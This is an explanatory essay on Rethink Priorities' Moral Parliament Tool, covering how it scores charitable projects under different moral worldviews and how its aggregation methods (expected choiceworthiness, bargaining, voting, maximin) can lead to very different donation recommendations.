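# Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool as a test of ways to combine moral views

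## How the tool turns a moral view into scores for projects

The Moral Parliament Tool is an interactive website for people who have money to give away and are unsure which moral view should guide them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to do the most good with limited resources, released it in 2024. Suppose a donor could spend a fixed budget on treating tuberculosis, improving conditions at shrimp farms or preventing pandemics. Even if the donor knew exactly what each option would achieve, they would still have to decide how much a shrimp's suffering counts next to a person's, and whether people who may live centuries from now count as much as people alive today. Many thoughtful donors have no settled answers to these questions but still have to divide the budget.

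Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is right, even when one knows the facts. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare being unsure whether eating meat is wrong, and so what to have for dinner, with being unsure whether it will rain, and so what to wear. The standard method for uncertainty about facts is to weight the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the action with the highest total. In a blog post, *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why this method is hard to apply to moral uncertainty. Many moral theories deny that one should always maximise expected value, and those that accept it may measure value differently. In his example, someone torn between the view that total happiness matters and the view that average happiness does is considering an action that adds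 5 units to the total but lowers the average by 2. Neither view provides a way to compare the gain with the loss.

Bostrom, working with Toby Ord, proposed imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to one's credence in it (one's degree of confidence, from 0 to 1). The delegates bargain, trade support across issues and vote, and one acts on the result. A person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism would live mostly for themselves but might give part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede other issues to win on the one that matters most to them. Bostrom added that the delegates believe each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes always wins. This belief gives even a bare majority a reason to bargain with the other delegates.

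Bostrom called the model "a bit under-determined". Newberry and Ord, who date the idea to 2006, were the first to treat it formally. They still described a family of possible solutions, because a parliament can use many different voting rules and agendas.

### From debate to calculation

Rethink Priorities' software version of the moral parliament uses arithmetic in place of debate. Arvo Muñoz Morán and Derek Shiller developed the tool, and Hayley Clatterbuck and Bob Fischer wrote the post that introduced it. It was meant to make arguments about giving more transparent, mainly for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the CRAFT Sequence* presents it as one of two beta tools for building a "giving portfolio" (the other deals with attitudes to risk) and warns that the recommendations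 are "only as good as their highly uncertain inputs".

The user first chooses the worldviews they think deserve some credence and gives each a number of delegates. Someone split evenly between Kantianism and common sense might give each ten. The tool then calculates a score for how strongly each worldview supports each project. Finally, it combines these scores into one budget, using an aggregation method the user picks from a menu. The delegates can also represent members of a group who disagree, and the calculation is the same.

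Most of the modelling happens in the middle stage. A label such as "Kantianism" does not specify how to score tuberculosis treatment, so the builders needed a systematic way to derive a score from the moral view.

### Worldviews as sets of weights

In the tool a worldview is a set of numbers saying who matters, what matters and how much risk is acceptable. The 2024 version groups the numbers under five components:

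- **Beneficiaries:** how much humans, mammals and birds, fish, and invertebrates count.
- **Population:** how much it matters whether someone is alive now, will exist soon or will exist in the future.
- **Effect type:** how much creating good things counts compared with preventing or removing bad ones.
- **Value type:** how much weight goes to pleasure and pain, to flourishing, and to justice and equity.
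- **Risk:** how far to avoid bad outcomes or to gamble on very good ones.

Under the first four components, each category gets a weight from 0 (no importance) to 1 (full importance). The weights within a component need not add up to 1, so a worldview can give every category full weight.

The Kantian delegate, for example, holds that morality means obeying universal rules that respect the rights of rational creatures. Rethink Priorities represents this view by giving full weight to humans and none to other animals, and by giving weight to justice and equity but not to pleasure or pain. Because Kantian duties not to harm are much stronger than duties to help, this delegate puts far more weight on averting bad outcomes than on creating good ones, and is highly averse to risk.

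A hedonistic consequentialist judges actions only by the pleasure and pain they cause, so pleasure and pain get full weight and flourishing gets none. The tool weights each kind of animal by its capacity for pleasure and pain, with default values from the organisation's earlier research on the moral weight of animals. A project that only spares shrimp from suffering can therefore score highly with the hedonist, though it scores zero with the Kantian. A welfarist consequentialist falls between the two and weights flourishing and pleasure equally. This delegate gives animals some weight, but much less than humans, on the presumption that animals cannot flourish in the relevant sense.

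These profiles leave out beliefs about facts. The builders accept that a real worldview might include such beliefs, such as how long humanity will last, but they store them all in the description of the projects. Delegates who disagree about whether shrimp matter therefore still share the same estimate of how many shrimp a charity will reach.

### Projects, scale and risk

The original tool contains 19 hypothetical projects, among them a Tuberculosis Initiative, Lawyers for Chickens and Artists without Borders. The builders designed them to bring out differences between worldviews, not to portray real charities accurately. Each project has a profile with the same components as a worldview's profile, but with shares instead of weights. For example, 90% of a project's benefits might go to humans and 10% to mammals and birds. The shares within a component should add up to 1.

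A project also has a scale, which is the value it would create if it succeeded and one fully valued everything it did. Scale is meant to capture the descriptive part of the judgement, which stays the same whoever is judging, but it is hard to estimate. The tool's Cassandra Fund project, for example, raises public awareness of threats to humanity's survival in order to get safety laws passed. Its default scale is more than a thousand times that of the tuberculosis project. Defending any such figure would require knowing how long and how happy the future would be once the threat had passed, and how much of the credit for that future belongs to a single fund. More modest projects raise similar questions. For example, nobody knows exactly how much a shrimp's life improves when a farm lowers the ammonia in its water.

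Projects may also fail, so the 2024 version adds risk settings, which give the probabilities that a project achieves nothing, achieves about what its scale indicates, succeeds far beyond that, or backfires. An invented project might have an 80% chance of achieving nothing, a 15% chance of achieving its scale, a 4% chance of achieving ten times its scale, and a 1% chance of doing harm equal to ten times its scale. A risk-neutral delegate would value it at 0.15 + 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.45 of its scale. A delegate who gave harm triple weight would value it at 0.25.

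Later versions define scale as expected value, which already includes the chance of failure. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues dropped the risk component because they judged that few of the projects carried large risks of failure or backfire. They add that attitudes to risk matter most when projects differ greatly in ways that expected value does not show.

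### A worked example

The arithmetic is easy to follow in the healthcare version because Clatterbuck and colleagues published every weight and share. This version has six dimensions instead of the original five components. Two of its projects respond to COVID-19, one by distributing antivirals to hospitals for severe cases and the other by funding research on a better vaccine. Two of its worldviews are Rule of Rescue, which gives priority to people in immediate danger, and Social Engineer, which favors transforming health systems to benefit future societies.

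The time dimension splits a project's benefit between present and future people. Antivirals give all of their benefit to present people, so their shares are 1 for the present and 0 for the future. Vaccine research has shares of 0.1 and 0.9. The Rule of Rescue worldview weights present people at 1 and future people at 0. Multiplying each share by its weight and adding the results gives antivirals 1.0 and vaccine research 0.1. The Social Engineer worldview weights the present at 0.25 and the future at 1, which gives antivirals 0.25 and vaccine research 0.025 + 0.9, or 0.925. Each total measures how much of the project's effect the worldview values on that dimension.

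To combine the dimensions, the tool multiplies these numbers together and then multiplies by scale:

**score = scale × (match on dimension 1) × (match on dimension 2) × …**

where each match is the sum, over the categories of that dimension, of the worldview's weight times the project's share. The table applies the rule to the published figures.

| Dimension | Rule of Rescue, antivirals | Rule of Rescue, vaccine research | Social Engineer, antivirals | Social Engineer, vaccine research |
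|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority to the worse off | 0.63 | 0.136 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Present or future people | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.925 |
| Incremental or systemic change | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Age of those who benefit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.333 | 0.739 |
| Saving or improving lives | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Autonomy or general well-being | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| **Product** | **0.310** | **0.002** | **0.007** | **0.346** |

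Rule of Rescue favours antivirals by ten to one on time alone, and by about 150 to one over all six dimensions. Scale doesn't affect these ratios because every project in the healthcare version has the same scale. Clatterbuck (2025) explains in *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* that this choice keeps the focus on moral differences.

Clatterbuck and colleagues' results show that the tool does not add the rows of such a table, although they describe the dimensions as "additive contributors" to a project's score. They report that a Libertarian delegate, who prizes people's freedom to make their own health decisions, strongly disfavours enforcing mask mandates. The mandates have a share of −0.2 on autonomy, which they reduce, and 1.2 on well-being. The Libertarian gives these dimensions weights of 1 and 0.2, so the match is only 0.04. Because this figure is so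 low, multiplying the rows puts mask mandates last among the five COVID projects, whereas adding them would put mandates second, which does not fit the reported result.

Because the tool multiplies across dimensions, a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero, however well the project does elsewhere. Multiplication also produces low scores for all projects under worldviews with many partial weights. Among the five COVID projects, the highest score is 0.67 under the Utilitarian worldview and 0.10 under the worldview focused on redressing past inequalities. This gap affects any aggregation method that puts the scores of different worldviews on one common scale, even though it doesn't show that the second worldview places less value on public health.

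The rule also assumes that a project's shares on one dimension are independent of its shares on another. Suppose a project's benefits are split equally between humans and chickens, and also equally between present and future beings. If all the humans who benefit live in the future, the project should score zero under a worldview that values only present humans. The rule instead gives it 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter of the project's scale. Users can avoid this error by entering the two effects separately, but they have to notice it first.

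Each score expresses how strongly a worldview supports a project. On the tool's website, Rethink Priorities lists the scores for nine projects under one worldview, Total Welfarist Consequentialism. Lawyers for Chickens gets 137.42, the Tuberculosis Initiative 53.81 and Artists without Borders 0.00. The scores have no natural unit, although the decimal places make them look precise.

Another setting affects how much a delegate values a budget, given the project scores. Charities often have diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar does less good than the one before. The tool assumes this by default, and the user can change how steeply returns fall or switch the assumption off. With it off, the value of a budget to a delegate is the sum of the project scores, each weighted by the money the project receives, so each delegate would want to give all the money to a single favourite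 project. The more steeply returns fall, the more reason each delegate has to spread the money.

### How far to trust the scores

The builders chose the default scales partly because they "yielded intuitive results" about how each worldview would rank the projects. That is reasonable for a teaching device, but it means a sensible-looking ranking is no evidence that the scoring works, since the builders used such rankings to set it up. Users can replace the defaults with their own estimates, but then they face the difficulty of choosing the scales.

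The other numbers were also hard to set. Rethink Priorities reports that its team spent many hours discussing which parameters to include and what values to give them, and struggled to reach consensus even though the stakes were low. The team often found several plausible ways to represent the same worldview or project. In the healthcare version, for example, one dimension concerns benefits to the worse off, and "worse off" could mean the poorest, the sickest or those whom society has historically marginalised. As a test, Clatterbuck and colleagues propose asking bioethics experts which policies follow from a given worldview and seeing how far their answers converge.

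*Navigating donation dilemmas* (Clatterbuck, 2025) introduced a customisable version of the tool that lets users write their own worldviews, projects and dimensions in a spreadsheet. This helps a user who objects to a particular number, but the judgements about how well each project serves each value still have to come from outside the tool.

Some moral views may not fit this method. Deontological theories hold that certain acts are wrong whatever good they do, and their followers often care more about whether an act is permissible than about how much value it creates. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory that absolutely forbids eating pork. It is unclear how to compare the wrongness of eating a pork pie on that theory with its wrongness on a utilitarian theory, which weighs gains and losses in welfare. In the 2024 tool, the first four components describe a project's results and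 the fifth describes attitudes to risk, so a Kantian has nowhere to enter an objection to the means a project uses.

Clatterbuck and colleagues concede that one should not model an absolute prohibition by simply subtracting from a project's score. They reply that there are already promising ways to express deontological theories in terms of utility, citing work on deontological decision theory by Seth Lazar and by Lazar and Graham, and that other kinds of dimension could capture values that do not simply add up. The multiplication rule partly supports the second point. A user could add a dimension for whether a project violates rights and have the Kantian give violations a weight of 0. A project that consisted entirely of violations would then score zero, whatever its scale. But a harmless project that achieves nothing would also score zero, whereas a deontologist would rank the forbidden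 project below doing nothing. Lazar's approach might solve this problem, but it is not part of the healthcare version, and the Kantian in the 2024 parliament remains closer to a cautious consequentialist who values justice.

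## The methods it offers for combining moral views

Once every worldview has a score for every project, the user has to choose how to turn the scores into one budget. Rethink Priorities described six aggregation methods when it released the tool in 2024: My Favorite Theory, Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC), approval voting, ranked choice voting, Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining. Clatterbuck and colleagues list these six plus Borda voting and maximin in their healthcare paper. Borda and ranked choice voting give all the money to a single project, while the other six methods can spread it over several.

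In an invented example that shows how the methods differ, a parliament has to divide a budget among projects A, B and C. Returns are constant, so a budget's score under a worldview is the average of the projects' scores under that worldview, weighted by each project's share of the money.

| | Share of seats | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldview 1 | 40% | 10 | 6 | 0 |
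| Worldview 2 | 35% | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Worldview 3 | 25% | 0 | 5 | 100 |

### How each method reaches its answer

My Favorite Theory adopts the budget that scores highest under the worldview with the most delegates. Here that is worldview 1, so all the money goes to A, although 60% of the delegates give A a score of zero.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) picks the budget with the highest average score, weighted by each worldview's share of delegates. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an option. Project A averages 4 (0.4 × 10), B averages 7.15 (2.4 + 3.5 + 1.25), and C averages 26.4 (0 + 1.4 + 25). With constant returns, no mixture of projects can have a higher average than the best single project, so MEC gives the whole budget to C.

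Maximin picks the budget that makes the lowest score any worldview gets as high as possible. Clatterbuck and colleagues call it Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst off fare. Giving everything to B would leave worldview 3 with a score of 5, and giving everything to A or C would leave at least one worldview with zero. A budget of about 28.6% for A, 67.9% for B and 3.5% for C gives all three worldviews about 6.93, and any other split would lower at least one score. The number of seats doesn't affect the result.

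Borda voting gives a project more points the higher a worldview ranks it. With three projects, a first place can count for 2 points, a second place for 1 and a last place for 0. When these points are weighted by seats, A gets 0.8, B gets 1.35 and C gets 0.85, so B wins. Ranked choice voting also uses rankings but eliminates projects one at a time. No project has a majority of first choices, so C is eliminated because it has the fewest, at 25%. Worldview 3's delegates then move to their next choice, B, which beats A by 60% to 40%.

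In approval voting, delegates approve every budget whose score passes a threshold, and the budget with the most approvals wins. If all the delegates use a threshold of 4, they unanimously approve giving everything to B, which scores 6, 10 and 5 with the three worldviews. They also all approve the maximin budget and a 40/35/25 split, so the winner depends on the tie-breaking rule. At a threshold of 6.5, only the maximin budget and others close to it keep unanimous approval. At a threshold of 9, no budget gets unanimous approval. The most support a budget can get is 65% of the seats, from the delegates for worldviews 1 and 3, who both approve only budgets that give roughly 90% to A and nearly all the rest to C.

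The Moral Marketplace gives each worldview a share of the budget equal to its share of delegates, and those delegates spend it as they like. With constant returns, they spend the whole share on their favourite project, so A gets 40%, B gets 35% and C gets 25%.

Nash bargaining takes this Marketplace split as its fallback and looks for a budget that the worldviews would gain from. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the general rule. Among the budgets that leave no worldview worse off than the fallback, choose the one that maximises

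**(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …**

where u is a worldview's score for the proposed budget, d is its score for the fallback, and p is one's credence in it.

The example has no such budget. If C gets one more dollar, keeping worldview 1 as well off as before means taking at least $2.50 from B and putting what remains after C's dollar into A, and worldview 2 then loses far more from B than it gains from C. If C gets one dollar less, worldview 3 needs $20 more for B to make up for it, and most of that has to come from A, which hurts worldview 1. If C's share stays the same, any shift between A and B hurts worldview 1 or worldview 2. The result therefore remains 40/35/25.

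A different fallback would change the answer. If failure to agree meant funding nothing, so that every worldview got zero, the same formula would give about 74% to B, 26% to C and nothing to A. Worldview 1 would score about 4.4, compared with 6.1 under the Marketplace split, so its delegates, the largest group, would rather have their own share of the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several fallbacks, including a lottery in which each theory's chance of dictating the choice equals one's credence in it, and find none that is clearly right. Moral theories inside one person's head don't actually negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if talks broke down that could settle the choice.

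### Putting different worldviews on one scale

Project scores have no natural unit. Dividing all of worldview 3's scores by ten gives 0, 0.5 and 10. The worldview's delegates still rank the projects in the same order and still consider C twenty times as good as B. The table shows A, B and C's shares of the budget before and after the change.

| Method | Original scores | Worldview 3's scores divided by ten |
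|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| MEC | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Maximin | 28.6 / 67.9 / 3.5 | 28.6 / 27.6 / 43.8 |
| Approval voting | Depends on settings | Depends on settings |
| Borda and ranked choice | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Moral Marketplace | 40 / 35 / 25 | 40 / 35 / 25 |
| Nash bargaining from the Marketplace | 40 / 35 / 25 | 40 / 35 / 25 |

MEC switches from C to B because the averages are now 4, 6.025 and 3.9. Maximin instead raises C's share from 3.5% to 43.8%, because worldview 3 has become the hardest to satisfy. Low scores for every project therefore reduce a worldview's influence under MEC and increase it under maximin, and the tool's multiplication rule can produce such scores.

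Putting the scores of different moral views on one common scale is called intertheoretic comparison. Economists have long faced the same problem in comparing people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that preferences alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea matters twice as much to Alice as the difference between beer and vodka matters to Bob. The tool makes scores comparable by applying every worldview's weights to the same figure for a project's scale. But philosophers dispute whether full weight means the same thing to a Kantian as to a utilitarian.

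One possible solution is to normalise the scores, for example by setting each worldview's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. Dividing worldview 3's scores by ten has the same effect here, since all three worldviews then run from 0 to 10. However, the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker is unsure whether only humans matter or all sentient creatures do. Cash transfers score 10 on the all-species view, vegan leaflets 20 and disease eradication 15. On the humans-only view, they score 10, 0 and 9. With equal credence in each view and scores normalised from 0 to 1, disease eradication wins. If a fourth applicant proposes injecting rats with random chemicals, which scores −50 on the all-species view and 0 on the humans-only view, the all-species range grows from 10 to 70. This shrinks the differences among that view's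 other normalised scores, and cash transfers win. To avoid this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest normalising only over options that no other option beats from every point of view.

### Fanaticism

MEC's sensitivity to units is closely related to a second problem, fanaticism, in which a view that one has little credence in dominates a decision because it assigns huge stakes. In the example, worldview 3 has the fewest seats but still determines MEC's choice. If worldview 3's share fell to 6%, with the other two keeping their relative sizes, MEC would still give everything to C. If worldview 3 scored C at 10,000, 0.1% of the seats would be enough.

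*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this worry by defining degrees of fanaticism, and proves that MEC is fanatical to the highest degree. It gives the example of a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. One room holds a collapsed person, and the other has a 50% chance of holding four people. The robot has 0.99 credence in a utilitarian theory that scores the collapsed person's room at −2 and the other at −1. It has 0.01 credence in a deontological theory that scores them at −1,000 and −10,000. The credence-weighted averages are −11.98 and −100.99, so the robot enters the collapsed person's room, as the deontological theory recommends, despite having almost no credence in that theory. Maximin makes the same choice, and would do so at any credence in the deontological theory above zero.

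The proof assumes that all the theories already share one numerical scale. A defender of MEC could therefore reply that the deontological numbers are wrong, but would then need a principled way to correct them. Szabo and colleagues instead propose replacing the average. One of their alternatives, Highest Median, which the tool does not offer, picks the option with the highest credence-weighted median score, and they prove that it is not fanatical. In the A, B, C case the medians are 0, 6 and 4, so B wins however much worldview 3 values C.

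It is also unclear whether a good method should rule out fanaticism altogether. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead, proved for uncertainty about facts, that every approach has one of three defects. The first is letting tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate. The second is timidity, where even an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff cannot make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. The third is violating transitivity, for example by ranking A above B and B above C, but C above A.

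### Following one view, ranking or averaging

My Favorite Theory is easy to apply and avoids both problems, since it uses only one worldview and never compares scores. Its main weakness is that the answer depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten variants, and 10% in egoism. Each variant has only 9%, so this person must follow egoism. The tool's users can face the same difficulty when they choose worldviews. If someone replaced worldview 1 with two nearly identical worldviews holding 20% each, worldview 2 would become the largest and the money would move from A to B.

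My Favorite Theory also ignores what is at stake for the other worldviews. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd gives a case with three options and two theories. The first theory, with 51% credence, scores the options at 10, 9 and −10, and the second, with 49%, scores them at −10, 9 and 10. My Favorite Theory picks the first option despite a 49% chance that it is terrible. MEC picks the middle option, whose average is 9, compared with 0.2 for the first. Most people would probably pick the middle option too.

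MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend MEC in their book *Moral Uncertainty*. Their central argument is that we should handle moral uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about facts, for which expected utility is the standard theory. MEC also shares some of that theory's consistency. If it ranks option A above option B, it also ranks a lottery between A and a third option C above a lottery between B and C with the same odds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that Nash bargaining can violate this condition.

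Voting methods suit moral views that only rank options, and MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule for such views. The tool's worldviews also specify how much better one option is than another, but Borda and ranked choice discard this information. Borda results also depend on which projects are on the list. If someone added three projects that every worldview ranked just below C, the Borda totals would become 3.6 for B and 3.85 for C, so C would win although no worldview's assessment of B or C had changed.

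### Dividing the money or bargaining over it

Many donors feel that the right answer is to divide the money, and that none of these methods captures this. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like proportional splitting, although no existing theory of moral uncertainty supported it. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* describes a "moral marketplace" in which an agent for each theory receives resources in proportion to one's credence in it, and the agents then negotiate. The tool's Moral Marketplace keeps the division but leaves out the negotiation.

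Lloyd's main example is a banker with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours protecting future generations. On each theory, a dollar to its own cause is five times as good as a dollar to the other. My Favorite Theory and MEC both give everything to health, although giving 60% to health and 40% to the future seems reasonable. MEC does so because the credence-weighted average score is 260 + 0.8*h*, where *h* is the percentage that goes to health, and this is highest when *h* is 100.

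Intuitions about splitting may be a bias. Lloyd discusses evidence that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered the reverse often put four-fifths into stocks. They seem to divide their money evenly among the funds they are offered. Lloyd replies that his intuition about the banker survives reflection much better than any intuition about splitting investments, and that moral uncertainty differs from uncertainty about facts. The first reply will not persuade someone who lacks the intuition. A proportional split is also insensitive to stakes. In the A, B, C case, worldview 3's share is 25% of the money whether C scores 100 or a million under that worldview.

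Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining approach can take some account of stakes without intertheoretic comparisons. Each theory's gains are measured in its own units, and changing the units does not change which budget has the highest product. Splitting a theory into identical copies does not change the result either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original. The approach often agrees with the proportional split. Lloyd shows that the banker divides the budget 60/40 if the fallback is the lottery that lets one theory dictate the choice and value rises linearly with money. The results differ if the health theory has diminishing returns. By that theory, a guaranteed amount somewhat below 60% is then better than a 60% chance of getting everything, and the bargain gives it less than its proportional share.

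Despite these attractions, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of MEC. One reason is that, with constant returns, their bargaining formula gives the same score to splitting the pot 60/40 as to tossing a weighted coin for all of it, though donors who want to split would rarely be happy with the coin toss.

A more practical difficulty is that the answer bargaining gives depends on how one groups decisions. In one example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory that cares mostly about the donation and a common-sense theory that cares mostly about the killing. If she considers both decisions together, the bargaining solution is to let the two die and donate to reducing extinction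 risk, which gives each theory a score of 9 out of 10. If she considers them separately, the solution is to toss a fair coin for each. A funder could face the same problem when deciding whether to settle all its grants at once or cause by cause.

Bargaining offers only partial protection against fanaticism. A theory that would do very badly under the fallback has a weak bargaining position, however much credence one has in it, so the outcome may favor a low-credence theory for which the fallback is acceptable. The tool limits this risk by using the Marketplace split as the fallback, since no worldview can then end up worse off than if it had spent its own share. But this also rules out any budget that is even slightly worse than the split by one worldview's standards.

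### A parliament that negotiates

In Newberry and Ord's parliament, by contrast, delegates negotiate before they vote, as in Bostrom's sketch. They can trade votes, propose new options or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote per motion. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. As in Bostrom's sketch, the delegates expect this lottery, but the option with the most votes wins.

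Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has the most credence, 40%, in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pie. The delegates of her other three theories all strongly oppose pork, and one group also objects to the clams. They judge that the parliament would probably settle on the curry, which nobody strongly opposes. This is an informed guess about how the delegates would negotiate, and someone else might guess differently.

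The tool fixes the scores in advance and calculates the result instead of leaving it to guesswork. Newberry and Ord describe My Favorite Theory as a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. MEC corresponds to range voting without deals or tactical voting, in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins. Of the tool's eight methods, only Nash bargaining models a negotiation, and it computes the outcome the negotiation should reach.

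Negotiation would not always lead to a compromise. In the A, B, C case, the imagined lottery would give each worldview the same average score as the Marketplace split. No group of delegates could improve on that by pooling its votes, so everyone would vote for their favourite and A would win with 40%. If the same parliament also had to settle another question that mattered far more to worldview 1, that worldview's delegates could support B in return for votes on that question. The tool cannot represent this exchange because it divides one budget at a time.

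## How far the recommendation depends on the method

In the A, B, C case, changing the method could move the whole budget from one project to another. But anyone can construct a case that does this, so results from the tool's own worldviews and projects matter more. In 2024 Rethink Priorities published two tests, one that varied a single fact about one project and one that varied the method. Marcus Davis, the organisation's chief executive, ran a larger set of tests in 2025.

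### Raising the stakes of one project

The first test concerns the Cassandra Fund, which publicises threats to humanity's survival. Rethink Priorities gave every worldview equal representation and compared the fund with a selection of other projects. The fund did poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting at its default scale, which was already more than ten times that of the shrimp welfare project. It did not rank first among all the tool's projects under any worldview, and it ranked only sixth even under Total Utilitarianism.

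Rethink Priorities then multiplied the fund's scale by ten. Many more worldviews now strongly favoured the fund, as did MEC and Nash bargaining, but approval voting still did not.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that five worldviews have equal numbers of seats and returns are constant. The fund scores 8 under two of them and 0 under the other three, which count only benefits to people alive today. A rival project scores 10 under all five. The fund's average is 3.2, so MEC gives the money to the rival. A tenfold increase in scale raises the fund's score to 80 under the first two worldviews but leaves it at 0 under the other three. Its average is now 32, so MEC gives everything to the fund. Under the Moral Marketplace, delegates for the first two worldviews move their 40% of the budget to the fund, and the rest stays with the rival. Nash bargaining starts from that split and leaves it unchanged.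 If delegates approve any budget that achieves at least 80% of what their ideal budget would, the winning budget still gives at least 80% of the money to the rival.

Person-Affecting Consequentialism, which counts only people who already exist, is one of the tool's worldviews under which increasing the fund's scale would not make it more valuable. If this worldview had the most delegates, no such increase would change My Favorite Theory's recommendation.

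Reasonable estimates of the fund's scale can differ by far more than a factor of ten, because the value of the future it might protect is so uncertain. Two donors who use MEC and hold the same moral views could therefore reach opposite decisions about the fund.

### A parliament of effective altruists

The second test kept the facts fixed and changed the method. Rethink Priorities based each worldview's number of seats on a 2019 survey that asked effective altruists which moral view they identified with most. About 67% chose utilitarian consequentialism, 12% other forms of consequentialism, 8% virtue ethics, 3.5% deontology and 9.5% something else. A quarter of the utilitarians leaned towards negative utilitarianism, which values avoiding suffering but not creating pleasure.

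The model parliament gives two-thirds of its seats to utilitarians, a quarter of them negative utilitarians. The largest groups of delegates represent Total Utilitarianism and Total Welfarist Consequentialism, which both count future people as much as present ones. The parliament chooses from nine projects, three in each of three cause areas, or broad fields of giving: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risk, which covers disasters such as severe pandemics.

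| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Catastrophic risk projects |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Spread over all three areas, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread, with similar results for both |

The largest worldview favours very large projects, even though most of their beneficiaries don't exist yet. Shrimp welfare and AI risk do well under MEC because some worldviews score each of them very highly. Shrimp welfare wins under ranked choice voting because many worldviews rank it near the top.

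The contrast between methods that concentrate the money and methods that spread it is more informative than the particular winners. The survey recorded each person's favourite view but not how uncertain they were. It also didn't provide a way to divide the utilitarian seats between worldviews that value future people and those that don't, so Rethink Priorities had to choose a split. That choice affects which worldview is the largest, and therefore the recommendation under My Favorite Theory. The team also gave Egalitarianism many seats to represent effective altruists who focus on animals, although the survey's question about moral theories did not identify them. The results therefore apply to a plausible parliament for this community, but they cannot show how its members would have divided the money in 2019, let alone today.

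In 2025 Rethink Priorities built parliaments for narrower choices. In one, half the delegates used the organisation's own estimates of animals' capacity for welfare and half used much lower estimates based on features such as neuron counts. Maximin gave all the money to farmed chickens, Borda and ranked choice gave it all to shrimp, and the Moral Marketplace, Nash bargaining and approval voting divided it among several kinds of animals.

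The method mattered less in a parliament that Rethink Priorities built around four global health charities, using moral weights from the charity evaluator GiveWell. When half the delegates also counted the welfare of farmed animals, MEC, the Moral Marketplace and maximin all gave less to Heifer International, which provides livestock to poor families. Maximin gave it the least of the three. Both groups of delegates ranked the same two charities first and second, so they had less disagreement to resolve.

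### The same beliefs, three different causes

In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025) ran the tool with four sets of credences. The first gave equal credence to every worldview in the tool, the second left out Nietzscheanism, the third included only the consequentialist worldviews, and the fourth spread credence unevenly over popular theories. For each set, he ran the tool with three projects from each cause area, then again with a tenth project that aimed to reduce the worst pest management practices.

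He found that, with the same moral and factual commitments, any of the three cause areas could receive at least 75% of the money, and in some cases nearly all of it, depending on the method. The recommendation still depended on the method when the parliament included only consequentialists. A donor who had settled every fact about the projects and how much they believed each moral theory might therefore still need to choose a method before knowing which cause to support.

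The 75% figure describes the extremes but does not show how many methods lead to each cause area, or whether those methods are equally plausible. Someone persuaded by the objections to My Favorite Theory and the Borda rule could set both aside, and the remaining methods' recommendations might differ less.

Davis would reply that the evidence is too weak to rule out many methods with confidence. Philosophers have studied the choice between them in depth only since about 2000, and their arguments often consist of showing that a rival method has counterintuitive results. People disagree about which results are counterintuitive and how much that should count. He compares the situation to that of a non-biologist considering ten theories about the origin of life that experts have argued over for decades, with little hope of decisive evidence. That person's credence in any one theory should not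 be much above 0.1. Davis also argues that even a compelling philosophical case for MEC is weaker evidence than a single randomised trial in social science, and effective altruists are usually reluctant to rely on a single trial.

Davis acknowledges that this argument is itself philosophical, but answers that he objects only to drawing highly confident conclusions from such arguments, especially on questions that few people have studied for long. His position is consistent, but the comparison with ten rival theories does not show how to divide credence among the tool's methods. The methods are not equally well defended, and some, such as the Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining, often give the same result.

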